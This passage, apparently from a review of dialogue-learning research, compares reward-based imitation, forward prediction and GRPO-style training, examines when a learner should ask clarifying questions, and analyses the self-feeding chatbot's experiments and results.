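Researchers now make a similar comparison with large language models. They call RBI "rejection sampling", and the usual alternative is GRPO, a descendant of REINFORCE that samples several answers to each question and uses their mean reward as the baseline. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Plain rejection sampling reached an average accuracy of 52.3% on three tests, REINFORCE 53.9% and GRPO 56.3%. A refined version of rejection sampling came within 0.2 points of GRPO. This version learned faster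 at first, but its answers soon became less varied and its progress slowed. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a model exploring less when it trains only on its successes.

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a wider gap on a synthetic counting task. GRPO reached 77.8%, while a model trained once on its own correct answers reached 66.9%, no better than before training. Training in three rounds, with new answers collected from the latest model each time, raised this to 70.1%. These results suggest that the near tie in 2016 may be partly due to the problem being easy, since each answer was a single choice from a list.

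### Stale answers did little harm

Li and colleagues also varied the batch size, which made little difference on either the bAbI stories or the film questions. They therefore left out the correction terms that reinforcement learning often needs when a batch contains answers from an older version of the policy.

That result does not seem to hold for language models. Xiong and colleagues' rejection sampling improved from 52.3% to 56.1% with the addition of such a correction and a limit on its size. In the 2016 experiments, though, the finding meant that the researchers could collect the workers' feedback in one large batch.

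### Six rounds of answering and retraining

Li and colleagues also tested the extreme case, in which each batch is a full dataset of questions, and repeated the cycle six times. The table shows the proportion of bAbI task 6 test questions the model answered correctly after each cycle.

| Round | Imitation of all its own answers | RBI | FP | FP, balanced | FP, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | FP, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | RBI + FP |
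|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A network that imitates all of its own answers learns nothing from the teacher, and its accuracy stays close to guessing. Reward-based imitation (RBI) uses only the rewarded answers, so a more accurate network gets more examples to learn from in the next round. An untrained network should answer roughly a sixth of 1,000 questions correctly and earn a reward for half of those, which gives RBI about 80 examples. Those were enough to reach 74% accuracy, at which the next round yields about 370 rewarded answers.

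RBI did this without random exploration. Li and colleagues think the untrained network's answers were varied enough for the first set of rewards to cover all the rooms. In task 3, where every right answer earns a reward, RBI reached 95% in the first round and 99% in the second, so the missing rewards mainly slowed its learning.

### Why FP collapsed

FP was almost perfect after one round, then fell to 30% accuracy in the fourth, recovered completely in the fifth and fell again in the sixth. Li and colleagues attribute the drops to a shortage of negative replies when the learner does well. After the third round it made no mistakes on the test questions, so it would have received hardly any negative replies in the next batch. If every reply is some version of "that's right", the network can predict the reply without tracking where anyone is, and training no longer teaches it to identify the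 correct answer. The resulting network is wrong about 70% of the time, so it receives hundreds of corrections, and the next network learns the task again from these.

The explanation is plausible, but the other results do not fully fit it. Since FP ignores the rewards, the results on task 3 are in effect a second run of the same experiment. FP scored 1.00, 0.19, 0.86, 0.30, 0.99 and 0.22 there. The fall after the perfect first round fits the explanation. The fall from 0.86 to 0.30 is harder to explain, because a learner that is wrong on 14% of the questions should still receive about 140 corrections. In task 6, by contrast, accuracy fell only from 99% to 96%, although the network with 99% accuracy made only about ten mistakes.

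Results are similar with random exploration at $\epsilon = 0.25$, which ensures that about a fifth of the answers are wrong. Accuracy still fell to 26% in the fourth round of task 6, while in task 3 it never went below 88%. A shortage of corrections is probably the main cause of the collapse, but the number FP needs seems to vary greatly from run to run.

Data balancing was a more reliable remedy. Li and colleagues group the teacher's replies and train equally often on each group. If 970 of 1,000 replies were positive and 30 negative, then in 1,000 training steps each negative example would come up about 17 times on average and each positive one about 0.5 times. Balancing could not help if there were no negative examples, but the program keeps a history of all the stories it has seen and can draw on older ones. In the simulation, the replies come from a small set of templates, so the program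 can pick a template at random and then pick a story that received it. Replies from real people would first need some form of clustering.

Exploration with $\epsilon = 0.5$ also kept FP stable, but a bot that guesses half the time answers at most 58% of the bAbI questions correctly while it collects feedback, however good its network is. The table does not show this drawback, which doesn't matter with a simulated teacher but would bother real users.

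Combining RBI with FP prevented the collapse without any exploration or balancing, probably because the two methods get most of their training signal at different times. When the learner is nearly always right, FP has few corrections to learn from, but RBI has about 500 rewarded answers to imitate, and these keep the network's attention from shifting.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a method related to FP in which an assistant writes several drafts, predicts how the user would reply to each, and shows only one. The user's reply to that draft becomes a training target. After the conversation ends, a simulated user replies to the discarded drafts. In principle, this could keep corrections in the training data even when the drafts that users see are good.

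### Ten thousand replies from paid workers

For the experiment with people, Li and colleagues used film questions that Mechanical Turk workers had written in their own words. They first trained a memory network on 1,000 of these questions with the correct answers, which gave it a test accuracy of 0.333. The network then answered 10,000 further questions, and workers wrote a reply to each answer. The researchers trained networks on these exchanges and tested them on about 8,000 other questions.

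The experiment varied $r$, the fraction of the 10,000 answers for which the learner was also told the reward. At $r = 0$, RBI had only the original 1,000 labelled questions to learn from.

| Fraction with rewards | RBI | FP | RBI + FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0$ | 0.333 | 0.358 | 0.431 |
| $r = 0.1$ | 0.340 | 0.358 | 0.438 |
| $r = 0.5$ | 0.365 | 0.358 | 0.443 |
| $r = 1$ | 0.375 | 0.358 | 0.441 |

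The most informative comparison is at $r = 0$, where RBI and the combined method have the same 1,000 labels and no rewards. The difference between RBI's 0.333 and the combined method's 0.431 therefore comes from the workers' replies. With 8,000 test questions, chance could easily move a score by 0.01, but not by 0.1. With the replies already in use, adding rewards for all 10,000 answers raises the score by only another 0.01, which may be noise.

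Li and colleagues also trained networks on correct answers alone. These scored 0.333 with 1,000 labelled questions, 0.429 with 5,000, 0.476 with 10,000, 0.526 with 20,000 and 0.599 with 60,000. By this measure, 10,000 written replies helped about as much as 4,000 extra labels. Li and colleagues write that the combined method, and even FP alone, gets close to fully supervised learning. That is reasonable for the combined method, which scored 0.441, but generous for FP, which scored 0.358, closer to the score with 1,000 labels than the score with 5,000.

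RBI's gain from complete rewards is surprisingly small. If the bot was right on about a third of the 10,000 questions, as it was in the test, RBI had some 3,300 correct answers to add to its 1,000 labels. It scored only 0.375, well below the 0.429 for 5,000 labels, probably because the added answers were to questions the bot could already answer. Chaudhry found the same bias in a language model's successful answers, where only 595 of the 7,961 examples that passed the filter came from the hardest third of the problems. Corrections have the opposite bias because they concern questions the learner gets wrong.

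### What the replies had to contain

Some of the workers' replies only said whether the answer was right, some named a correct answer and others gave a hint. To find out which content mattered, Li and colleagues replaced the replies to the same 10,000 answers with scripted ones. The replies in the first two rows use the templates from Weston's tasks 2 and 3, and those in the third use a random mix of the two.

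| Replies | FP alone | RBI + FP, no rewards | RBI + FP, all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, yes or no only | 0.188 | 0.382 | 0.408 |
| Scripted, with the right answer after a mistake | 0.361 | 0.473 | 0.494 |
| Scripted, half of each | 0.328 | 0.459 | 0.478 |
| Written by workers | 0.358 | 0.431 | 0.441 |

With only "yes" and "no" to predict, FP alone scored 0.188, far below the network that had collected the answers. Weston's results on film questions also showed little sign that FP could learn from such replies.

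Yes/no replies were more useful to a network that also trained on the 1,000 labels. It reached 0.382 without rewards, about the same as RBI with every reward (0.375). That makes sense because a written "yes" and a reward of 1 contain the same information. The labelled questions may have helped FP interpret the replies by directing the network's attention to plausible answers from the start.

When scripted replies name the right answer and all the rewards are available, the learner receives the answer to every question as either a correction or a confirmation. The combined method then scored 0.494, roughly the score expected from 11,000 labels. FP therefore seems able to extract almost all the information in a correction with a fixed format. With the workers' replies, the score was 0.441. The drop probably came from both the varied wording and the many replies that did not name the answer,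 but the experiment does not separate these effects.

The content of feedback also matters for current language models. Song and colleagues had a model revise its answers after reading a critique, then trained it to produce the revised answers on the first attempt. The method worked less well when they replaced the critiques with statements that only said whether the answer was correct. When they instead trained the model to predict the critiques, as in FP, it solved 88% of a set of logic puzzles, compared with 37% when it was trained on rewards alone. The gain on competition mathematics was much smaller, from 53% to 57%. A larger language model wrote these critiques, so the results are weak evidence about feedback from people.

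### How human the loop was

Li and colleagues present the Mechanical Turk experiment as validation of their approach. It shows that a network can learn from replies that people wrote freely, which Weston had not tested, but people were less involved in the rest of the loop than the paper's title suggests.

The workers saw the correct answers next to the bot's answer, so the researchers already had a label for every question they collected feedback on. They could have trained on those labels directly and would probably have done better, given the score of 0.476 with 10,000 labels. The feedback would save work only where people can react to an answer more easily than they can supply one. The researchers also computed the rewards themselves, by comparing the bot's answers with the known ones, instead of collecting them from the workers. This makes the rewards more accurate than ratings from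 users would be. They tuned the training settings on a validation set of about 8,000 questions, eight times the number of labelled questions in the training set.

Workers wrote replies to finished pairs of questions and answers rather than conversing with the bot, and all 10,000 replies formed one batch. About two thirds of the bot's answers in that batch were wrong, so the replies included many corrections and FP's collapse could not occur. The experiment therefore did not test whether balancing would prevent the collapse with human replies.

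Li and colleagues ran a second round with scripted feedback. The network that had scored 0.478 with the mixture of scripted replies answered another 10,000 questions and received replies of the same kind. Its accuracy rose to about 0.50. The result hardly depended on how many rewards the learner received or how often it answered at random. Even a learner that chose all of its answers at random scored 0.497 or 0.498.

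The experiment studied how a model learns from its own answers, but surprisingly, those answers apparently did not matter. Li and colleagues suggest that forward prediction (FP) can use the feedback on wrong answers too. If the teacher often names the right answer, a randomly chosen wrong answer is about as useful as one the model predicted. In this setting, the model learned mostly from the teacher's replies, and the main benefit of the second round may have been the 10,000 additional questions.

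### Corrections and rewards in a booking system

Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018), a group largely at Google, combined corrections and rewards differently in *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*. They first trained a system for booking cinema tickets on existing dialogues, then let it talk to users under its own policy. After each turn, an expert user corrected its record of what the customer wanted, such as the film, the date or the number of tickets. These corrections are labels for fixed slots, so the system could learn from them by ordinary supervised learning, without a method like FP.

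Correcting the system at every turn takes a lot of work, so after 500 or 1,000 dialogues the researchers switched to a reward at the end of each conversation. A completed booking earned 15 points, a failure earned none, and each turn subtracted one point. The researchers then used REINFORCE to improve a whole sequence of actions, which is harder than improving a single answer, as Li and colleagues did. An early misunderstanding can lead to situations that the training dialogues did not cover, where further mistakes are more likely.

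The system's record of the customer's wishes was completely right in 84.6% of cases on a fixed test set, but in only 50.5% of cases in live dialogues with unfamiliar phrasings. Corrections raised the live figure to 67.5% after 500 dialogues. A system that learned from rewards alone, with no earlier training, still failed at most bookings after 10,000 dialogues.

A simulated user held the training conversations, despite the paper's title. Mechanical Turk workers afterwards read 100 dialogues from each version of the system and rated every turn from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.99 for the version trained only on existing dialogues, 4.38 after corrections, and 4.60 after corrections and rewards.

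## Learning when to ask the teacher a question

In two of Weston's tasks, a script inserted a request for help after every mistake the learner made. In *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li and colleagues let the learner ask before it answers, and in some of the experiments it has to decide whether a question is worth the penalty for asking. The learner is again a memory network that answers questions about films.

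### Three reasons to ask

The paper's nine tasks cover three situations in which a student might need help. In the sample dialogues, the teacher asks which film Tom Hanks starred in, and the answer is *Forrest Gump*.

A learner may not understand the teacher's question. The simulator creates this situation by misspelling words, as in "Which movvie did Tom Hanks sttar in?" The learner asks, "What do you mean?", and the teacher replies, "I mean which film did Tom Hanks appear in." In a variant, the learner suggests the rewording and the teacher says yes or no. The simulator misspells words differently in the training and test sets, so memorising the training errors won't help the network on the test set.

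Sometimes the learner has the fact it needs but doesn't find it among the others. It asks, "Can you give me a hint?", and the teacher points to the database entry that lists Tom Hanks among the actors in *Forrest Gump*. In a variant called fact verification, the learner picks a fact and asks whether it is relevant. If it picks the fact that Tom Hanks directed *Larry Crowne*, the teacher says no.

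In the remaining five tasks, the learner lacks knowledge it needs to answer the question. Depending on the task, the simulator hides every fact about Tom Hanks, every fact about *Forrest Gump*, every fact about who starred in which film, only the fact that links the actor to the film, or all of these. The learner says, "I don't know. What's the answer?", and the teacher gives the answer. After five unrelated questions and answers, the teacher repeats the original question.

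### Training and testing with and without questions

In the first experiments, a script played the learner, as in Weston's work, and gave the right final answer half the time. Li and colleagues generated one set of training dialogues in which the learner always asked a question and another in which it never did. They trained a network on each set by reward-based imitation (RBI), then tested both networks with and without questions.

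The results below come from a version of the memory network designed for unfamiliar words. It averages each word's vector with those of the neighbouring words, so a word the network has never seen still gets some meaning from its context.

| Task | Never asks | Asks only in the test | Asks only in training | Asks in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misspelling, asks for a paraphrase | 0.754 | 0.726 | 0.640 | 0.889 |
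| 2. Misspelling, proposes a reading | 0.742 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.807 |
| 3. Fact not found, asks for a hint | 0.883 | 0.947 | 0.716 | 0.985 |
| 4. Fact not found, checks one fact | 0.888 | 0.959 | 0.852 | 0.987 |
| 5. Name in the question missing | < 0.01 | 0.224 | < 0.01 | 0.639 |
| 6. Answer missing | < 0.01 | 0.120 | < 0.01 | 0.885 |
| 7. Relation missing | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.143 | 0.893 |
| 8. Linking fact missing | 0.339 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.884 |
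| 9. All three missing | < 0.01 | 0.058 | < 0.01 | 0.908 |

Asking questions in both training and testing gave the best result on every task. Each figure is the best of ten runs, and the paper gives no averages or spread, so small differences in the table are unreliable. Most of the gains from asking are much too large for this to matter.

The gain on task 6 is less impressive than it looks, because the learner's memory doesn't contain the answer until the teacher states it, and a learner that doesn't ask has no chance of answering correctly. The score of 0.885 mainly measures how well the network can retrieve the teacher's answer after five other exchanges. The standard memory network still scored below 0.01 after the teacher gave the answer, probably because its vector for an unknown film title contained no useful information, whereas the context-aware network could recognise the title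 as something that follows "the answer is".

If a network is trained to ask questions but then can't ask them, it does worse than a network that never asked during training. Its accuracy is 0.640 compared with 0.754 on task 1, and 0.154 compared with 0.339 on task 8. Li and colleagues compare it to a student who has become dependent on the teacher's help. Training on an even mixture of dialogues with and without questions largely solves the problem. Accuracy on task 1 is then 0.751 when the learner can't ask and 0.846 when it can. A deployed bot would need something like this, because users may ignore its questions.

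The paper's discussion wrongly describes the "asks only in the test" condition as asking during training, and reports that it is worse than never asking on the first four tasks. That is true for the standard network, but the context-aware network improved on tasks 3 and 4. In those dialogues, the scripted question or the teacher's hint repeats the relevant fact, which may help even a network that has never seen such an exchange.

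Tasks 2 and 4 make asking look easier than it is, because in the test the script always proposes the right reading or the relevant fact. Li and colleagues so ran another test in which the standard network had to choose the question itself. On task 4 it scored 0.480, compared with 0.540 when the script chose the question and 0.482 for a network that never asked. Asking did not help, then, when the network had to work out which fact to ask about. On task 2, asking still raised the score slightly, from 0.340 to 0.382.

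Adding forward prediction (FP) of the teacher's reply to the learner's question raised the standard network's accuracy from 0.660 to 0.742 on task 5 but lowered it from 0.373 to 0.320 on task 2.

### Replies from people

For tasks 4 and 8, Mechanical Turk workers wrote the teacher's questions and replies, in about 10,000 training dialogues and 2,500 test dialogues per task. The learner's questions kept their fixed wording. With the context-aware network, asking raised accuracy from 0.308 to 0.797 when the linking fact was missing, and from 0.712 to 0.774 in fact verification. These are again the best of ten runs. A learner trained with questions but tested without them again did worse than one that never asked, scoring 0.137 and 0.679 respectively.

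One sample dialogue suggests why people's replies are harder to use. The teacher asks which film Joshua Close wrote, and the learner asks whether this has to do with Close starring in *In Their Skin*. The worker replies, "No we were looking for who wrote the film not who starred in it." But Close also wrote *In Their Skin*, so it is the right answer. A learner that took "no" to rule out the film would get the question wrong.

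Li and colleagues conclude that human data are better for training than simulated data. On the fact verification task, the model scored 0.774 when trained on 10,000 human dialogues and 0.714 when trained on more than 100,000 simulated ones. On the missing-fact task, the scores were 0.797 and 0.788, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 2,500 test questions. Training on both sources gave the best scores on the two tasks, 0.792 and 0.825 respectively.

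The researchers collected the dialogues first and trained the network on them afterwards. Workers replied to scripted questions with the correct answers in front of them, and the trained network never asked a person a question. The paper nonetheless describes this as a bot that asks humans questions and learns to outperform one that only answers.

### When a question is worth its cost

If questions were free, the learner should always ask, since a reply can only add information. Users would soon lose patience with such a bot. In the reinforcement learning experiments, Li and colleagues therefore subtract a cost $c$, between 0 and 2, from the reward whenever the learner asks:

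| | Learner asks | Learner does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | $1 - c$ | $1$ |
| Final answer wrong | $-1 - c$ | $-1$ |

The table implies a simple rule for when to ask. Let $p_0$ be the learner's chance of a right answer without asking and $p_1$ its chance after hearing the teacher's reply. The expected rewards are

$$E_{\text{no question}} = p_0 - (1 - p_0) = 2p_0 - 1, \qquad E_{\text{question}} = 2p_1 - 1 - c$$

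Asking is better when the second is larger than the first, which means

$$2(p_1 - p_0) > c$$

The factor of 2 is the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. Suppose a learner would be right 60% of the time without asking and 85% of the time after a reply. Asking raises its probability of being right by 0.25, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is below 0.5. With a penalty of 0.3, the learner's expected reward is 0.4 if it asks and 0.2 if it doesn't. With a penalty of 0.6, the expected reward for asking falls to 0.1.

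A learner should ask a question only if it expects the reply to raise its reward by more than the penalty for asking, so being unsure is not enough. If it is already 95% sure, the reply can raise its chance of being right by at most 0.05, which is worth 0.1 in reward, so it should not ask when the penalty is higher than that. The same limit applies to a very unsure learner whose chance would rise only from 10% to 15%. With a penalty of 2 or more, asking can never increase the total reward.

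The earlier accuracies roughly indicate which costs matter in each task. Proposing a reading of a misspelled question raised accuracy by 0.065, which would justify a cost of up to 0.13. Asking for a missing answer raised it by almost 0.885, which would justify a cost of up to about 1.77. The paper's charts are consistent with these estimates, since the cost axis ends at 0.3 for misspelled questions and at 3 for missing answers.

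In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues tested whether people weigh questions in a similar way. Their model uses expected regret, which is how much a person can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In one experiment, 125 participants chose how a bartender should answer "What drinks do you have?" They preferred to ask the customer a question first mainly when the menu was long and the customer's taste was unknown. In a second experiment, participants rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. The ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when the instruction was ambiguous, but no further when it had more possible meanings. They rose by another 4 or 5 points when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. In Li and colleagues' set-up every mistake is equally serious, so their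 learner never has to consider how serious a mistake would be.

### Good, medium and poor students

The online learner first decides whether to ask the teacher a question, then chooses its answer. One memory network makes the first decision. A separate network chooses the answer if the learner asked, and another does so if it did not. REINFORCE trains all the networks on the total reward for the dialogue.

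Li and colleagues got better results by training only the answering networks during the first 8 of 16 passes through the data. The rule above suggests why. If a learner can't yet use the teacher's replies, $p_1$ is about equal to $p_0$ and every question is a net loss. The learner could stop asking questions before it had learned to benefit from the replies.

The experiments compared three kinds of student. A good student has all the relevant facts and sees no misspellings. A poor student gets only misspelled questions or incomplete facts, depending on the task. A medium student is like the good student for half of the questions and like the poor student for the other half.

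The paper presents results for tasks 2 and 6. The good student doesn't ask about spelling, since it already understands the question, but it does ask for the answer in task 6 when the penalty for asking is low. The poor student always asks when the penalty is low and asks less as it rises. The good student stops asking at a lower penalty than the medium and poor students, as the rule predicts, because it has less to gain. As the students ask less, accuracy falls more for the poor and medium students than for the good one.

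Only the medium student tests whether the network learns when to ask. A poor student faces the same problem on every question, so it can do well by always asking when the penalty for asking is low and never asking when it is high. A medium student should ask only on a particular half of the questions. Li and colleagues report how often it asked and how accurate it was, but not whether it asked on the correct half. The curves also show only the best of five runs, because the results varied considerably.

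### Several questions, and answers worth keeping

In these experiments the learner decides whether to ask, but the task determines what kind of question it asks. A learner confused by a misspelling, for example, never has to choose between asking for a paraphrase and asking for a hint. The learner can also ask only once, so it never has to judge whether the first reply was enough.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests a language model under almost the same reward, allowing up to three questions and deducting 0.1 for each. The seven-billion-parameter model had to work out which item a shopper meant, and the shopper was a script that always replied accurately. Without training, the model asked at least one question in 52% of the cases that needed none and asked nothing in 74% of the cases that needed a question. Its average reward was 0.486, below the 0.584 it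 would have received by never asking. Training it to imitate an ideal questioner raised the average to 0.938. Further training with GRPO, a descendant of REINFORCE, did not improve on this, and in one of five runs the model nearly stopped asking second questions. The paper's own method, which trains a separate component to choose between asking and answering, much like the 2016 design, reached 0.940.

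Learning what to ask may require its own reward. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question according to how much the user's reply raises a fixed model's probability of the correct answer. This is close to measuring $p_1$ against $p_0$ directly. A second reward favours asking about ambiguous requests and penalises asking about clear ones. On a set of financial questions, a prompted model asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones. After training, a model of the same size did so on 87% and 26%, respectively. A language model that knew the intended meaning played the user.

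Questions also burden some users more than others. Li and colleagues' networks do not receive this burden as an input, so they must be retrained when it changes. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes an assistant that receives this information with the request and can adjust to it. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), simulated users reply to each question, and the training comparisons favor a direct answer when asking and answering directly turn out equally well. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes the same trade-off in training Claude, which has to pause when a request is ambiguous without stopping at every uncertainty.

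Li and colleagues mention a student who writes down a missing fact for future use. But their learner keeps the teacher's answer only in that dialogue's memory, so it would have to ask again if the same gap came up in another test conversation. *Lifelong and Interactive Learning of Factual Knowledge in Dialogues* (2019) proposes a system that adds users' answers to a permanent database. It assumes that users answer truthfully, which matters more when one person's mistake can affect later conversations with others.

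## The self-feeding chatbot

The learners of 2016 answered questions with known answers, so a script could mark each answer right or wrong. A script can't do this for small talk because there is no list of acceptable replies to check against. If someone mentions fish, "Yes, I love seafood!" and "Yuck, fish is gross" are both good replies, and a remark about knee trouble is a bad one. A correction also tells the learner less in small talk, because a suggested reply about fish is only one of many good ones, whereas "No, the answer is kitchen" gives the only right answer to the question about Mary.

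Hancock and colleagues addressed this problem in the last of the four FAIR papers, published in July 2019. Their bot collects training examples from its own conversations, which is why they call it self-feeding. When people seem content, it learns to imitate what they say. When they seem dissatisfied, it asks what it should have said and learns to predict their answer.

The learner in *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* asked for help before it answered, whereas Hancock and colleagues' bot asks after its partner has reacted to its answer. They argue that a bad model is also bad at predicting its own mistakes, but that a reaction such as "What are you talking about?" is easy to recognise.

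### The training cycle

Before deployment, the bot trains on two tasks. The first is to choose the next message in a conversation, using examples from conversations between two people. The second is to estimate whether its partner is satisfied. The examples for this task come from paid workers, who chatted with an early version of the bot and rated each of its replies from 1 to 5. Hancock and colleagues counted a rating of 1 as dissatisfied and ratings of 3 to 5 as satisfied, and discarded the 2s to separate the two classes more clearly.

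During deployment, the bot sends a message and the person responds with $y$. Let $x$ be the conversation up to and including the bot's message. The satisfaction classifier takes the latest exchange, including $y$, as input and outputs a score $\hat{s}$ between 0 and 1.

If $\hat{s}$ is above 0.5, the program saves the pair $(x, y)$ as a new training example, which Hancock and colleagues call a human-bot example, and the conversation continues. The target is always the person's message, so the bot learns what a person would say in its position. This makes sense in small talk because both sides are doing the same thing.

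If $\hat{s}$ is below 0.5, the bot says, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" The program saves the person's answer $f$ as the target of a feedback example, with the conversation before the bad reply as its context. The bot then thanks the person, clears its history and asks for a new topic. From time to time, the researchers retrain the bot on both old and new examples.

Hancock and colleagues present the feedback task as an extension of forward prediction (FP), but it differs from Weston's version, in which the network received the learner's answer and predicted the teacher's reaction to it. According to *Self-feeding Chatbot*, the ParlAI page for the project's code and data, the researchers removed the mistake, the complaint and the request so that the context would look like normal conversation. The network therefore predicts what a person would suggest at that point without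 seeing the bot's bad reply. This is closer to imitating a teacher's suggestions than to learning which replies are wrong.

### Two complaints from the logs

One conversation in the paper's appendix starts with a worker asking, "what's the last mistake you made?" "Mistake" was one of three random words that the interface had offered as topics. The bot asks what the worker does and mentions its own toothpick business. The worker objects, "that's not what i asked."

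The classifier recognises the complaint, and the bot asks what it could have said in response to the original question. The logged request is longer than the one in the main text and includes the phrase "whether i messed up or not", which covers false alarms. The worker answers, "told me about a recent mistake." The bot says it will try to remember that and asks for a new topic.

This produces one feedback example. Its context is the question about the last mistake, and its target is "told me about a recent mistake". The toothpick business doesn't appear in it. The target would be odd to say in conversation, and it doesn't contain an actual mistake for the bot to talk about. But the example connects a question about mistakes with a message about mistakes, which the bot had failed to do.

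Later in the same conversation, the worker asks how old the bot's children are, and the bot replies that it is thrilled to have air conditioning again. The worker writes, "that has nothing to do with what i said", but this time the classifier misses the complaint, and the bot goes on to describe how it straightens its hair. The cycle therefore treats the complaint as a satisfied message and makes it a target for imitation, so the bot would learn to respond to news about air conditioning with the same complaint.

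The miss is surprising because another worker had written the same sentence during rating collection and had given the bot's reply a 1. Before they had a classifier, Hancock and colleagues used six hand-written text patterns to detect complaints. One matches "i" followed later by "said", "asked" or "told", and should have matched this sentence.

### One ranking model for two tasks

The bot uses two Transformer encoders. One turns the context $x$ into a vector and the other does the same for each candidate reply $y$. The score of a reply is the inner product of the two vectors:

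$$s(x, y) = E_1(x) \cdot E_2(y)$$

In training, the other replies in the same batch serve as wrong candidates. With a batch $B$ of 128 examples, the model has to pick the true reply out of 128:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(x, y)}}{\sum_{y' \in B} e^{s(x, y')}}$$

The feedback task has the same form, with the person's suggestion $f$ in place of $y$. It uses the same two encoders with the same weights, so training on suggestions directly changes how the model ranks replies. A special marker at the start of each suggestion identifies the task. Each batch contains examples from only one task. The researchers multiplied the feedback loss by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, tuned on validation data. The satisfaction classifier is a Transformer with its own weights.

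The networks were small even for 2019, with one or two layers. According to ParlAI, training took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor. The bot's only context was its own previous message and its partner's response.

The bot chose its replies from a fixed list of the distinct messages in the human-human training data. These had to be encoded only once, so at each turn the bot just encoded the new context and compared it with the stored vectors. New feedback could change how the bot ranked the messages but did not add any to the list. If a worker suggested a good reply that was not on the list, the bot could learn to predict it as feedback but could not say it.

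### Where the examples came from

The human-human examples come from PersonaChat, a collection of short conversations between paid workers. Each worker played an invented person, described in a few sentences, while getting to know a partner. Hancock and colleagues used the conversations without these profiles. This makes the task harder, because a reply such as "I have four children" is easier to predict when the model is given a profile that mentions them. The training set has 131,438 examples, each consisting of a message and its context.

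The first version of the bot trained on 20,000 of them. It collected 2,500 satisfaction ratings, and the researchers used 1,000 of these to train the classifier. The second version, which could detect complaints, held 17,250 conversations with workers and collected 40,000 feedback examples, or about 2.3 per conversation. The researchers retrained the bot with half of these examples, and the third version collected another 20,000. The main experiments used all 60,000, along with 60,000 human-bot examples from the logs.

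ParlAI's training files contain about 132,000 human-bot examples and 61,000 feedback examples, so the classifier detected dissatisfaction with roughly one response in three.

Nobody cleaned the workers' suggestions. Hancock and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 into four types:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usable verbatim | 53.0% | "my favorite food is pizza" |
| Contains a usable reply | 24.5% | "you could say hey, i'm 30. how old are you?" |
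| Instructions | 14.5% | "answer the question about having children!" |
| Several options | 8.0% | "you could have said yes or no, or talked more about your mustang dream." |

Nearly half of the suggestions would therefore sound wrong if the bot repeated them word for word. The marker presumably helps because the model can learn that people phrase suggestions differently from ordinary replies.

The best model ranked the true suggestion first among 20 in 68.4% of cases, compared with 46.3% for ordinary replies. Suggestions are probably easier to predict because they often repeat words from the question. For instance, a worker who asked about favourite music told the bot it could have named a type of music.

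### How much the deployment examples helped

The test conversations are between two people. The test measure is hits@1/20, the share of cases in which the model ranks the person's actual reply first among 20 candidates. The other 19 are random messages from the same data, so guessing scores 5%. The columns below give the number of human-human training examples, and each score is the average of 20 training runs.

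| Deployment examples added | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 44.7 |
| 20,000 human-bot | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.2 | 45.5 |
| 60,000 human-bot | 35.4 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| 20,000 feedback | 35.0 | 38.9 | 41.1 | 45.4 |
| 60,000 feedback | 37.8 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| 60,000 of each | 39.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 |

Both kinds of deployment examples helped at every size, and combining them always worked best. The standard deviation between runs was 0.3 to 0.8 points, so the gain from 30.3 to 39.7 is very clear. The gain from 44.7 to 46.3 is also statistically significant, but some of the smaller differences in the last column could be noise.

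In the first row, a model with 20,000 human-human examples and all 120,000 deployment examples scored 39.7, slightly more than a model with 60,000 human-human examples. The deployment examples were therefore worth a little over 40,000 human-human examples, or about a third of one each. At the other end of the table, going from 60,000 to 131,000 human-human examples raised the score by 5.6 points, or about one point per 13,000 examples. At that rate, the final 1.6 points were worth about 20,000 more human-human examples, and probably more, because the curve was flattening.

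Hancock and colleagues estimate that 20,000 feedback examples helped about as much as 60,000 human-bot examples, which they call somewhat surprising because so many of the suggestions were unusable as replies. They explain that each feedback example concerns a situation in which the bot had just failed, while human-bot examples come from parts of conversations that were already going well. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with film questions, where corrections taught the learner more than rewards for answers it already knew. A feedback example takes more effort to collect, however, because the person has to stop and write a suggestion, whereas human-bot examples are a by-product of normal chat.

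If feedback helps because it addresses a bot's current failures, feedback on an improved bot should help more than feedback on an old one. Hancock and colleagues tested this with 20,000 human-human examples and 40,000 feedback examples. The score was 36.7 when all the feedback came from the second version of the bot, and 37.1 when half came from the retrained third version. The 0.4-point gain is small but statistically significant. The same test with human-bot examples gave 35.4 and 35.3, so using examples from the newer bot made no difference there.

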